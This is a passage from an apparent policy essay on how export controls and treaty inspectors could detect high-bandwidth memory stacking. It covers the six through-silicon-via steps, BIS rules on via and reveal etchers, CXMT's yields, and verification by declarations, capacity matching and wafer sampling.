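SK Hynix had six packaging and test buildings in Icheon and Cheongju in mid-2025, according to *SK hynix to build new back-end fab in Cheongju*. It is building a seventh in Cheongju, where it will do both fab and packaging work. But its Indiana plant will package and test wafers made in South Korea, with mass production due in the second half of 2029, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SK hynix promises groundbreaking future for US Korea AI*. The Investor's *SK weighs further US expansion beyond Indiana* gives the plant's planned capacity as several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year. An inspector there should find a large memory-stacking plant that doesn't need a deep silicon etcher.

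Samsung may eventually split the work among three sites. Its Cheonan campus already handles wafer-level packaging, while Onyang has assembled and tested ordinary memory for 35 years, as 이 (2026) writes in *[메가 프로젝트 첫 삽]'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드*. The new Onyang line will stack, bond and inspect HBM, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 온양서 '패키징 승부수'…HBM·파운드리 동시 강화*. If Cheonan continues to do the wafer-level work, a batch could get its vias in Pyeongtaek, have them exposed in Cheonan and be stacked at Onyang.

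A search limited to one campus can miss a fab involved in HBM production. Micron's new HBM packaging plant is next to its existing facilities in Singapore, as the company announced at the groundbreaking. But the fab it is expanding to raise HBM output is in Hiroshima, Japan, according to *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production* (Hsiao, 2026).

### Where wafers can wait or travel

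The steps from etching to polishing are hard to split between plants. Seeded wafers can't wait long for plating, because the copper film oxidises. The larger obstacle is that via-middle wafers still need most of their wiring. If another plant did the plating, the fab would have to send out half-finished wafers with open holes, then take them back and add fine wiring without letting in dirt or stray copper.

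Once the wiring is finished, the wafer is much easier to move because it is still at full thickness and the copper is sealed in. It can wait in storage or travel to another company, as Amkor's incoming wafers do. SK Hynix will probably ship its Korean wafers to Indiana in this state too, in which case the Indiana plant will do the reveal.

Thinning makes the wafer fragile. SK Hynix trims the wafer's edge beforehand, because grinding would otherwise leave a sharp rim that can chip, and a crack starting there can ruin the wafer. The base wafer then stays on its carrier while machines place core chips on the wafer. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to do the thinning, back-side bumping and stacking near each other. Once moulded in resin, the finished stacks are sturdy enough to ship to customers.

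The natural place to split the process is therefore between the fifth and sixth steps, but each half then looks like an operation other than memory stacking. A DRAM fab that hands over its wafers before thinning has the same five steps as an image-sensor line with copper-filled vias. A packaging plant that receives those wafers has much the same tools as Amkor's interposer line. The wafers distinguish memory stacking from these other operations, because they contain memory cells and vias about 50 µm deep.

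### Stacked memory that skips or replaces a step

Hybrid bonding of individual HBM chips eliminates the solder bumps but still requires all six steps, and its adoption has been slow. In 2023, SK Hynix planned to use hybrid bonding in future products such as 16-layer HBM. The standards body JEDEC then raised the permitted height of a stack from 720 to 775 µm, which Patel and colleagues say made room for 16 layers without hybrid bonding. Micron is now sampling a 16-layer HBM4 stack, according to 권.

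Bonding whole wafers before making the vias removes the reveal step. The method works for a small memory, as in Sony's 2017 camera sensor. SAIMEMORY's nine-layer stack would be a much closer rival to HBM, but its prototypes are not due until 2027, so there is no commercial product yet to compare with HBM4. Micron's HBM4 stack delivers more than 2,800 gigabytes per second, according to 권.

Yield is a serious obstacle to bonding whole wafers. A manufacturer stacking separate chips can test each one and use only those that work, but bonding whole wafers joins every chip to the ones above and below it, whether or not they work. If 90% of the chips on each of nine wafers work, and the faults fall at random, only 39% (0.9⁹) of the stacks will contain nine good chips. At 98% per wafer, the figure is 83%. Spare memory cells can repair some faults, but the manufacturer needs far better wafers than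 it would for chip-by-chip stacking.

Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that China's largest toolmakers are buying their way into hybrid bonding, and that analysts see denser stacking as one of the few options left to Chinese firms that cannot get tools for the smallest transistors. Hybrid bonding tools can also join logic chips and camera sensors, so the purchases do not show that anyone is using them to build memory.

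Other designs don't put conductors through the silicon. In an ordinary memory stack, the manufacturer plates new contact pads on each chip, glues one chip on top of another and connects each to the package with fine wires. Phone memory still used this method in 2023, partly because of its cost (Chip Scale Review, 2023). In the same issue, *Fan-out wafer-level package for memory applications*, by Son, Sung and colleagues at SK Hynix (2023), presents a thinner package that surrounds the chips with resin and can itself be stacked.

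Vertical wires or copper posts can carry signals down through the resin beside the chips. A manufacturer making posts may plate copper into openings in a thick photoresist, then strip the photoresist away. This process doesn't require a deep silicon etch, a liner inside a hole or a reveal step.

Such stacks are much slower than HBM if they keep the interface of ordinary phone memory. A phone's memory package typically has 64 data wires. At 10 gigabits per second on each wire, it would deliver 80 gigabytes per second, less than a thirtieth of the bandwidth of Micron's HBM4 stack. A designer could add packages to compensate, but Patel and colleagues note that a processor usually has only two edges free for memory.

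The designer could also use more wires. If each chip in a twelve-high stack carried an equal share of HBM4's 2,048 data connections, it would need about 171, or one every 75 µm along one 12.8 mm edge, which doesn't look impossible. Supplying power would be harder. The HBM4 part that ServeTheHome describes has more than 20,000 vias, and fitting that many contacts around the chip's rim would mean one every 2.4 µm. Thicker conductors could carry more current, so fewer would be needed, but they would still deliver power only at the edge. According to Patel and colleagues, SK Hynix instead spread power vias around the chip for HBM3E and increased the total number of vias almost sixfold, which cut one voltage drop by up to 75%.

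| Design | Change to the six steps | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM with hybrid bonding | None | Expected with HBM4E and HBM5 |
| Whole wafers bonded before the vias are made | No reveal | In camera sensors since 2017; SAIMEMORY prototypes due in 2027 |
| Tungsten vias, as Tezzaron used | No copper seed or plating | A niche method |
| Wires or posts beside the chips | No vias through the silicon | Wire-bonded stacks are common, but leading AI accelerators use HBM |

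In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (late 2025), Zakaria judged that hybrid bonding and other ways around the memory bottleneck were nowhere near adoption. That still looks right for leading AI accelerators, so an inspector can reasonably expect all six steps to occur somewhere in the production of their memory. The expectation is weaker for slower memory, and it may stop holding for leading accelerators too if SAIMEMORY reaches mass production in 2029 as planned.

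### What a missing step is worth

The earlier invented example can show how much the choice of boundary matters. In it, one line in 100 stacked memory. Of the lines that did not, 8% exposed vias. This group consisted of the 5% that had all six steps and the 3% that were packaging plants receiving wafers with vias already in them.

Suppose that only 30% of memory-stacking operations do all six steps in one building, but 90% do all six across the sites their wafers pass through, and the other 10% use a process that omits a step. An inspector who follows the wafers will also trace packaging plants' interposers back to the foundries that etched them, so the share of innocent operations with all six steps rises from 5% to 8%.

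| Where the inspector looks | Probability of stacking if all six are found | Probability of stacking if any is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One building | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| The flow of wafers | 10% | 0.1% |

The inspector began with a 1% probability of memory stacking. Failing to find the full set in one building barely changes that, because most stacking operations would not have the full set in one building. Failing to find it anywhere along the whole flow cuts the probability to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the inspector sees every tool. If the inspector misses some, failing to find the full set is weaker evidence against stacking.

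A step may also be missing because the plant is unfinished. *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (Lee, 2026) reports that Samsung will install 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) of equipment at Onyang in stages. SK Hynix's new Cheongju building is due to have its wafer-testing lines by October 2027 and its wafer-level packaging lines by February 2028, according to The Korea Times (2026). For about four months, the building could contain memory testers but no packaging line. Micron moved the first tool into its Singapore plant on 19 November 2026 and expects output early in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026). An equipment list from that plant could therefore be out of date within weeks.

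A plant can also change products. Samsung's Cheonan plant is phasing out the packaging of Exynos phone processors and reassigning the equipment to HBM, according to *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM* (Tsai, 2026). A list of the plant's tools could look much the same before and after the change, but the incoming wafers would be different.

Following wafers is harder than searching a building, because they may pass through two companies and two countries. But knowing even part of their route can be informative. If DRAM wafers leave a fab with copper-filled blind vias, someone must intend to expose those vias later.

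## How export controls and inspectors could use the sequence

A government can try to control the machines that another country's factories buy, even though it usually cannot follow wafers through those factories. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two kinds of TSV etcher to the US export rules, one that makes the via holes and one that exposes the vias from the back of the wafer. These machines do the first and last of the six steps. BIS put much lighter controls, or none, on the tools for the four steps in between.

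### The two etchers in the US rule

Exporters need a licence to send either machine to Macau or to a country in Country Group D:5, which lists countries under US arms embargoes and includes China. Item 3B001.c.4 covers machines designed for TSV etching that meet all of these conditions:

- an etch rate above 7 µm a minute
- a variation in etch depth of no more than 2% across the wafer
- an aspect ratio of at least 10:1

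BIS believes 10:1 describes the vias in advanced packaging but not those in older processes. It added the conditions on speed and evenness because volume production needs both. If no other restriction applies to the buyer or the end use, officials decide applications case by case. A Chinese sensor maker could therefore apply for such an etcher and explain what it was for.

Item 3B001.c.3 covers reveal etchers that have endpoint detection for TSV reveal, a way to compensate for the uneven thickness that grinding leaves, at least two independent radio-frequency power sources, and at least two independent gas sources. BIS gives an HBM chip as its example of a product that needs this etch. The item applies only to dry etching, so it does not cover potassium hydroxide systems, which can also expose vias.

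BIS wanted to slow China's production of AI chips, not to detect hidden factories. Even so, it chose the two steps that supplied all the evidence in the invented example of 10,000 production lines.

The rule also covers foreign machines that contain a chip made with US technology. Grunewald and Akula think this covers practically every supplier outside China, but the rule exempts companies in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls.

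### How well 10:1 separates old vias from new ones

The vias described in earlier sections offer a rough test of BIS's belief.

| Via | Width and depth | Aspect ratio | Reaches 10:1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car camera package | 50 or 60 µm each way | About 1:1 | No |
| Atomica's copper vias | 15 by 50 µm, or 50 by 250 µm | 3:1 or 5:1 | No |
| HBM2 core chip | 10 by 75 µm | 7.5:1 | No |
| CEA-Leti's planned sensor | 10 by 80 µm | 8:1 | No |
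| Current HBM core chip | About 5 by 50 µm, or smaller | About 10:1 | Borderline |
| ITRI interposer | 10 by 105 µm | 10.5:1 | Yes |
| Teledyne DALSA's copper vias | 5 by 100 µm | 20:1 | Yes |

BIS was right about ordinary sensor packages, whose vias are far below the limit, but a MEMS foundry's vias exceed it. The HBM2 chip's vias are also below the limit. CXMT was still making HBM of that generation in February 2026, according to Grunewald and Akula, so it may not have needed a controlled etcher for its vias.

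A small design change would bring current HBM under the limit. A via 5.5 µm wide and 50 µm deep has a ratio of about 9:1 and takes up 21% more area than one 5 µm wide. The extra area matters on a crowded memory chip but is not prohibitive.

An etcher could also narrowly miss the other two conditions and still be nearly as useful. At 6 µm a minute, a 50 µm via takes 8.3 minutes to etch instead of 7.1, so a factory would need about a sixth more etchers. A machine whose depths vary by 3% instead of 2% adds half a micrometre of variation to a 50 µm via, which is small compared with the 2.5 to 5 µm of unevenness that grinding already leaves in the silicon over the vias. A manufacturer with slightly inferior etchers would pay more per wafer but could still make HBM.

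### The four steps in between

The table shows how the December 2024 rule treats the tools for each step. Item 3B991 is a much older and broader category of chipmaking equipment.

| Step | Treatment in the rule |
|---|---|
| Deep etch | Licence for China if the etcher meets 3B001.c.4 |
| Liner | General vapour deposition tools fall under 3B991 |
| Barrier and seed | General sputtering tools fall under 3B991 |
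| Copper plating | The rule lists cobalt plating but not copper plating |
| Polishing | 3B991 excludes single-side polishers |
| Reveal | Licence for China if the etcher meets 3B001.c.3; tools for the backs of wafers under 100 µm thick fall under 3B991 |

BIS controls 3B991 equipment only for anti-terrorism reasons, which alone do not require a licence for exports to China. A supplier does need a licence if the buyer is on a special part of the Entity List, the main US list of restricted companies, and separate rules restrict sales of equipment for use in making advanced chips. CXMT was not on the Entity List in February 2026. Grunewald and Akula attribute its absence largely to Japan's lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China.

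BIS had good reason not to control the tools for the middle steps, because every fab with copper wiring uses similar ones. As a result, though, an official could learn from licence records that a company wants a via etcher, and perhaps a reveal etcher, but usually not whether it also has liner chambers and plating cells. The applications for the two etchers may also come from different suppliers in different years, so someone would have to connect them.

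The United States has considered wider controls since then. The White House's AI action plan called for restrictions on the subsystems of chipmaking machines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025). An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require officials to identify the most important chipmaking equipment and factories every year for five years. They would have to consider whether rival countries already make the equipment themselves, because such production is the main weakness of the control on via etchers.

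### A control on linked machines

Item 3B001.e in the same rule does concern a combination of tools. It covers automated systems that move wafers between process chambers without taking them out of the vacuum. The system must have connections for more than two functionally different tools that are themselves on the control list.

This item would not cover a TSV module. Plating and polishing are wet processes, so a vacuum system cannot link all six steps. Only listed tools count towards the total, and ordinary oxide and sputtering chambers are not listed. For that reason, the item would probably not cover the SPTS platform in STMicroelectronics's sensor line, which etched vias and deposited their liners.

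BIS regulates the linking system because a company can buy it as a single product, but nobody sells a TSV module that way. A factory assembles one over months or years using equipment from several suppliers, and only someone who knows about all the purchases can see that they belong together. An inspector inside the factory is much better placed to see this than a licensing official.

### Chinese via etchers

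Chinese companies no longer depend on imports for the deep etch, according to Zakaria. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises that its TSV300E etcher can make vias as narrow as 1 µm and as deep as several hundred µm. Naura, another Chinese toolmaker, publishes no specifications for its PSE V300, but Zakaria expects it to perform similarly. He says current HBM vias are 3 to 5 µm wide and under 100 µm deep, which is well within AMEC's advertised range.

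Zakaria concludes that Chinese machines already match the parameters BIS controls. This is probably true of the aspect ratio, although the minimum width and maximum depth in an advertisement may come from different vias. He gives no figures for etch rate or evenness, and he warns that the machines may be slower than advertised. He also says that outsiders cannot tell whether the published specifications are true.

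His strongest evidence is indirect. CXMT seemed to have as much TSV capacity as the leading memory makers, so he inferred that it had no serious trouble making vias. That inference depends on an outside estimate of capacity, and capacity doesn't show how many of the vias work or who made the etchers, which CXMT could have imported before the controls took effect.

The reveal etch could be a more serious obstacle, but Zakaria does not discuss it. If Chinese toolmakers have no good plasma reveal etcher, a memory maker could etch with potassium hydroxide instead, or rely on machines it already owns. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Under BIS's rule, moving a stored machine into the factory it was always meant for does not count as a new transfer, so a company could install its stockpile years later without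 applying for another licence.

Export controls also make equipment harder to use as evidence, because they push Chinese factories to buy from AMEC or Naura instead of American or Japanese suppliers. Those American and Japanese suppliers know what equipment their customers have, and foreign governments lose that source of information when a factory switches.

### What CXMT's equipment did and did not reveal

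CXMT is the best available test of how well outsiders can estimate HBM production from tools. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company began making HBM3E in small quantities in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, in which a manufacturer runs wafers before fully proving the process, and gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. Hüber's *20-30 % Yield* reports that several Chinese companies had samples to test by late October.

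Those samples came from a process in which only 20% to 30% of the chips worked. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links CXMT's decision to start production anyway to China's memory shortage and limited access to foreign equipment. A company facing ordinary competition would probably have waited for yields to improve.

*2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on the small Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives CXMT's yield as 30% in the wafer fab and 70% in packaging. Multiplied together, these come to 21%, close to the 20% overall yield it reports. If the figures are right, CXMT loses far more chips in the fab than in packaging, where the chips are stacked. The fab makes both the vias and the memory cells, so the figures don't show which of them fail.

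Zakaria had reported other difficulties a year earlier. CXMT was struggling to introduce a new insulator and metal in the transistors around the memory cells. It was also adopting SK Hynix's method of joining all the layers in one heating step, which depends on a resin that SK Hynix developed over years with its supplier. An inspector would learn almost nothing about either problem from an equipment list.

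Low yields explain only part of the gap between CXMT's estimated TSV capacity and its output. With 25% of chips working instead of SK Hynix's 70%, the same number of wafers would produce a little over a third as many good chips, which is still much more than trial quantities. CXMT may have left many of its via tools idle, used them for development, or never installed as many as analysts predicted. Someone with the tool logs could distinguish between these explanations within a day, but outsiders don't have them.

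The via count could be more useful than the tools for judging what CXMT makes. HardverFokusz.hu reports that CXMT's eight-layer stack has 3,000 TSVs per layer and performs closer to HBM3 than HBM3E. That via count is lower than in SK Hynix's HBM3 and far lower than in HBM4. An inspector with one wafer could count the vias directly.

### Huawei's memory with no named maker

Huawei announced its own "proprietary" HBM in September 2025, but outsiders don't know which production line makes it. Grunewald and Akula suggest that CXMT might make most of it, or that Huawei might make it with partners. The supply chain through XMC and SJSemi is another possibility.

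Finding HBM in a Huawei processor doesn't prove that anyone in China stacked it. Before the controls took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks from Samsung, according to figures that Grunewald and Akula collected. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so that is enough for about 1.6 million of them. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies also reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to simple processors that were legal to export, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged from the companies' revenues that this trade had stopped.

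Taking a processor apart might show that its memory came from neither Samsung nor SK Hynix. It would be much harder to tell from the chip which factory etched the vias and which exposed them.

### What treaty proposals say about factories

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI treaties. Three include inspections of chip fabs, and two include export controls on fab equipment, but none of the policies in the comparison concerns a particular manufacturing step such as via etching or reveal.

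*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for the construction of new fabs and inspecting existing ones. Inspectors might check that a fab makes no more than an agreed number of chips, or only approved designs. The paper lists extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and silicon wafers as examples of equipment and materials to restrict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds cameras, inventory audits and interviews with staff as ways to check a fab's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production.

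The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor, along with logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. If monitors cannot track production at a factory, AI chip production there would have to stop. The treaty's technical body would oversee any closure or change of products at a monitored factory.

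Under the draft, members may normally sell AI chips to one another, but a sale of AI chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of the whole executive council, led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that the stricter rule for equipment is needed because an AI chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can go on producing chips long after its owner's country has left the treaty. They leave the monitoring methods and the definitions of AI chip factories and relevant hardware to an annex they have not written, where a list of TSV tools would belong.

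One of their precedents does not transfer well to memory. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles that left a former missile factory and were large enough to carry a relevant missile. A bare 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams. At 25 minutes a wafer, one plating cell could fill the vias of about 1,700 wafers a month. Together, those wafers would weigh about 220 kilograms and fit in a van. Monitors would have to open the wafer carriers at the gate or seal them inside the factory.

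A treaty that included China would have an important advantage over US export controls, because AMEC and Naura would have to report their sales, as Applied Materials and SPTS would. Inspectors could then compare the reported sales with the machines they found.

### Declaring the tools and matching their capacities

First, the owner of every site that etches, fills or exposes vias would submit a declaration listing the process chambers for each of the six steps by model, including machines in storage. The declaration would also give the wafer size, the product and the site that receives the wafers next. It should also include wet etchers and grinders, because they can replace a plasma reveal etcher.

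Inspectors could seal any machine the owner says is idle. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. A seal on a reveal etcher would show whether anyone had used the machine, without disclosing anything about how it works.

The next step is to check whether the capacities fit together and match the declared product. The smallest number of chambers a step needs is

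n = W × t / 1,440

where W is the number of wafers a day, t is the time in minutes that each wafer spends in the chamber, and 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The table applies this to a line that handles 10,000 wafers a month, using the process times given earlier and rounding up.

| Step | HBM vias, 50 µm deep | Sensor vias, 10 µm deep |
|---|---|---|
| Deep etch | 2 chambers at 7 minutes | 1 chamber at 1.4 minutes |
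| Copper plating | 6 cells at 25 minutes | 2 cells at 5 minutes |
| Reveal etch | 1 chamber at 1.5 minutes | None |

Real factories need more than this because machines stop for loading, cleaning and repairs. But if a plant declared only shallow sensor vias and had six cells devoted to via filling, inspectors would have reason to ask why. Solder bumps might account for the extra cells, and inspectors could check this in the tool logs.

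Even a small surplus could matter. A twelve-high stack contains twelve chips with vias, counting the base chip. If each wafer holds about 450 chips, one plating cell could fill the vias for nearly 65,000 stacks in a month, before any losses. That is enough for about 8,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. If only a quarter of the stacks worked, they would still supply 2,000 accelerators. The draft treaty would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

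Capacity matching works better for large discrepancies than for small ones. The operator of a factory with twenty plating cells could plausibly explain one spare as a reserve for breakdowns, so inspectors would have to check what the cells processed.

### Examining sample wafers

If a factory secretly uses a share f of its wafers for HBM, and inspectors pick n wafers at random, the chance that they find at least one is

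1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted wafer by random sampling, inspectors need 29 samples if 10% of wafers are diverted, 59 if 5% are, and 299 if 1% are. On a line that processes 10,000 wafers a month, 1% is only 100 wafers, so random sampling is a poor way to find a small diversion. Inspectors could do much better by using the plating logs to choose wafers with a single long filling run.

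The best time to take samples is between polishing and thinning, when the wafers are easy to handle and may be about to leave for another site. Inspectors would check for memory cells and measure the width, depth and spacing of the vias.

Inspectors could do most of this with an infrared microscope, because infrared light passes through silicon. Its resolution of about a micrometre is fine enough to show 5 µm vias and the large blocks of memory cells, but far too coarse to show the design of a cell. Measuring depth accurately might still require cutting open one wafer, preferably a scrapped one.

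Inspectors also need to account for the wafers and stacks that leave. US export rules already require similar accounting on a small scale. Under an exception for some HBM exports, an American or allied company can send HBM to certain packaging plants in China if the plant sends back the finished products. The company must count the stacks inside them. According to BIS, a discrepancy of more than 1% is a warning sign that the company must resolve before it ships again. If it cannot, it must report the missing quantity within 60 days. A treaty could apply the same method to wafers travelling from a fab to a reveal plant, with an allowance for breakage.

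### Asking for the product

Inspectors who find all six steps should ask the owner to name a product that needs them and to show it. An interposer maker could produce finished interposers, orders from processor companies and a wafer partway through production. A DRAM maker might show its stacked server modules. The explanation has to account for all six steps and for the amount of equipment, since a research project would not need enough tools for 10,000 wafers a month.

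Invented figures can again illustrate how much this question could add. In the earlier example, 100 of the 595 lines with all six steps stacked memory. Suppose 95% of the other 495 can show a real product that explains their tools, and 10% of the memory-stacking lines can fake one convincingly.

| Result | Lines that stack memory | Other lines | Probability of stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 100 | 495 | 17% |
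| Explanation holds up | 10 | 470 | 2% |
| Explanation fails | 90 | 25 | 78% |

The question separates the two groups far better than another tool would, but the result depends on how carefully inspectors check the answer. If half of the stacking lines could pass with false documents, a line whose owner gave a successful explanation would still have about a 10% probability of being a stacking line. Inspectors should therefore compare the owner's records with those of its customers and suppliers.

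The treaty also has to define which products it restricts. BIS's definition of HBM would be a good starting point because it is based on performance, not on how the manufacturer joins the chips, so it would also cover a fast stack made without a reveal step. It covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack or package, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. An HBM4 stack measuring 12.8 by 11 mm delivers nearly 12 GB/s per mm², and Sony's camera chip with a DRAM layer delivers about 0.1. Micron's stacked server module would meet the definition only if all its memory packages together covered less than 37 mm².

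### Acting on what inspectors find

A good scheme would tie each response to a finding that rules out more of the innocent explanations. Inspectors should not simply award a point for each tool, because a company that wants vias buys most of the tools together.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A few of the six steps | Record them |
| All six steps, and a product that accounts for their capacity | Check the records once a year |
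| All six steps, and unexplained capacity or no confirmed product | Request tool logs and sample wafers |
| DRAM wafers with vias, and no declared destination | Follow the wafers to the next site |
| Undeclared stacks above the treaty's bandwidth limit | Report a violation |

Inspectors should be able to move a plant down this scale as well as up. If the sample wafers turn out to be interposers, the inspectors should withdraw their request and record why. If they find DRAM wafers with vias at a plant that has only some of the tools, they should move straight to the fourth row, since another site may have the rest.

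Having the full set of tools should never be enough to publicly accuse a company of stacking memory. Interposer makers would be wrongly accused most often. A standing declaration of their products and customers would save them from explaining the same tools at every visit.

### Trade secrets and cost

Memory makers have good reasons to resist inspection. Their plating chemistry, yields and recipes for making vias are valuable to competitors, and inspectors from a rival country might pass them on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their draft treaty could leak sensitive information. For sensitive data centres, it allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Fabs could have a similar arrangement.

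Much of the useful evidence reveals little about the process. Plating logs, for example, are still useful with the recipes removed. Samples from the plating bath are more intrusive because the bath's additives are part of what a supplier sells, so inspectors should ask for them only if a real dispute remains after checking the logs and wafers. Inspectors don't need the yield to verify that a plant makes interposers, but they would need it to estimate how many working stacks an HBM plant produces.

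On-site visits are also expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US policy institute IAPS, recommends saving them for high-risk cases when checking where exported chips have gone. It suggests video inspections, or walkthroughs directed remotely by an auditor, as an alternative. Video could confirm that a sealed etcher was still in place, but it would be much less reliable for inspecting a whole factory because the owner could avoid showing the relevant room.

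An owner who knows the procedure could move the reveal step to another company, use a wet etcher or leave a building out of the declaration. Suppliers' sales records could expose a missing machine, but the owner might have bought it before the treaty began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will work well for claims about chip production. They might work especially well here, because a hidden HBM line would need process engineers, maintenance crews and people to carry the wafers.
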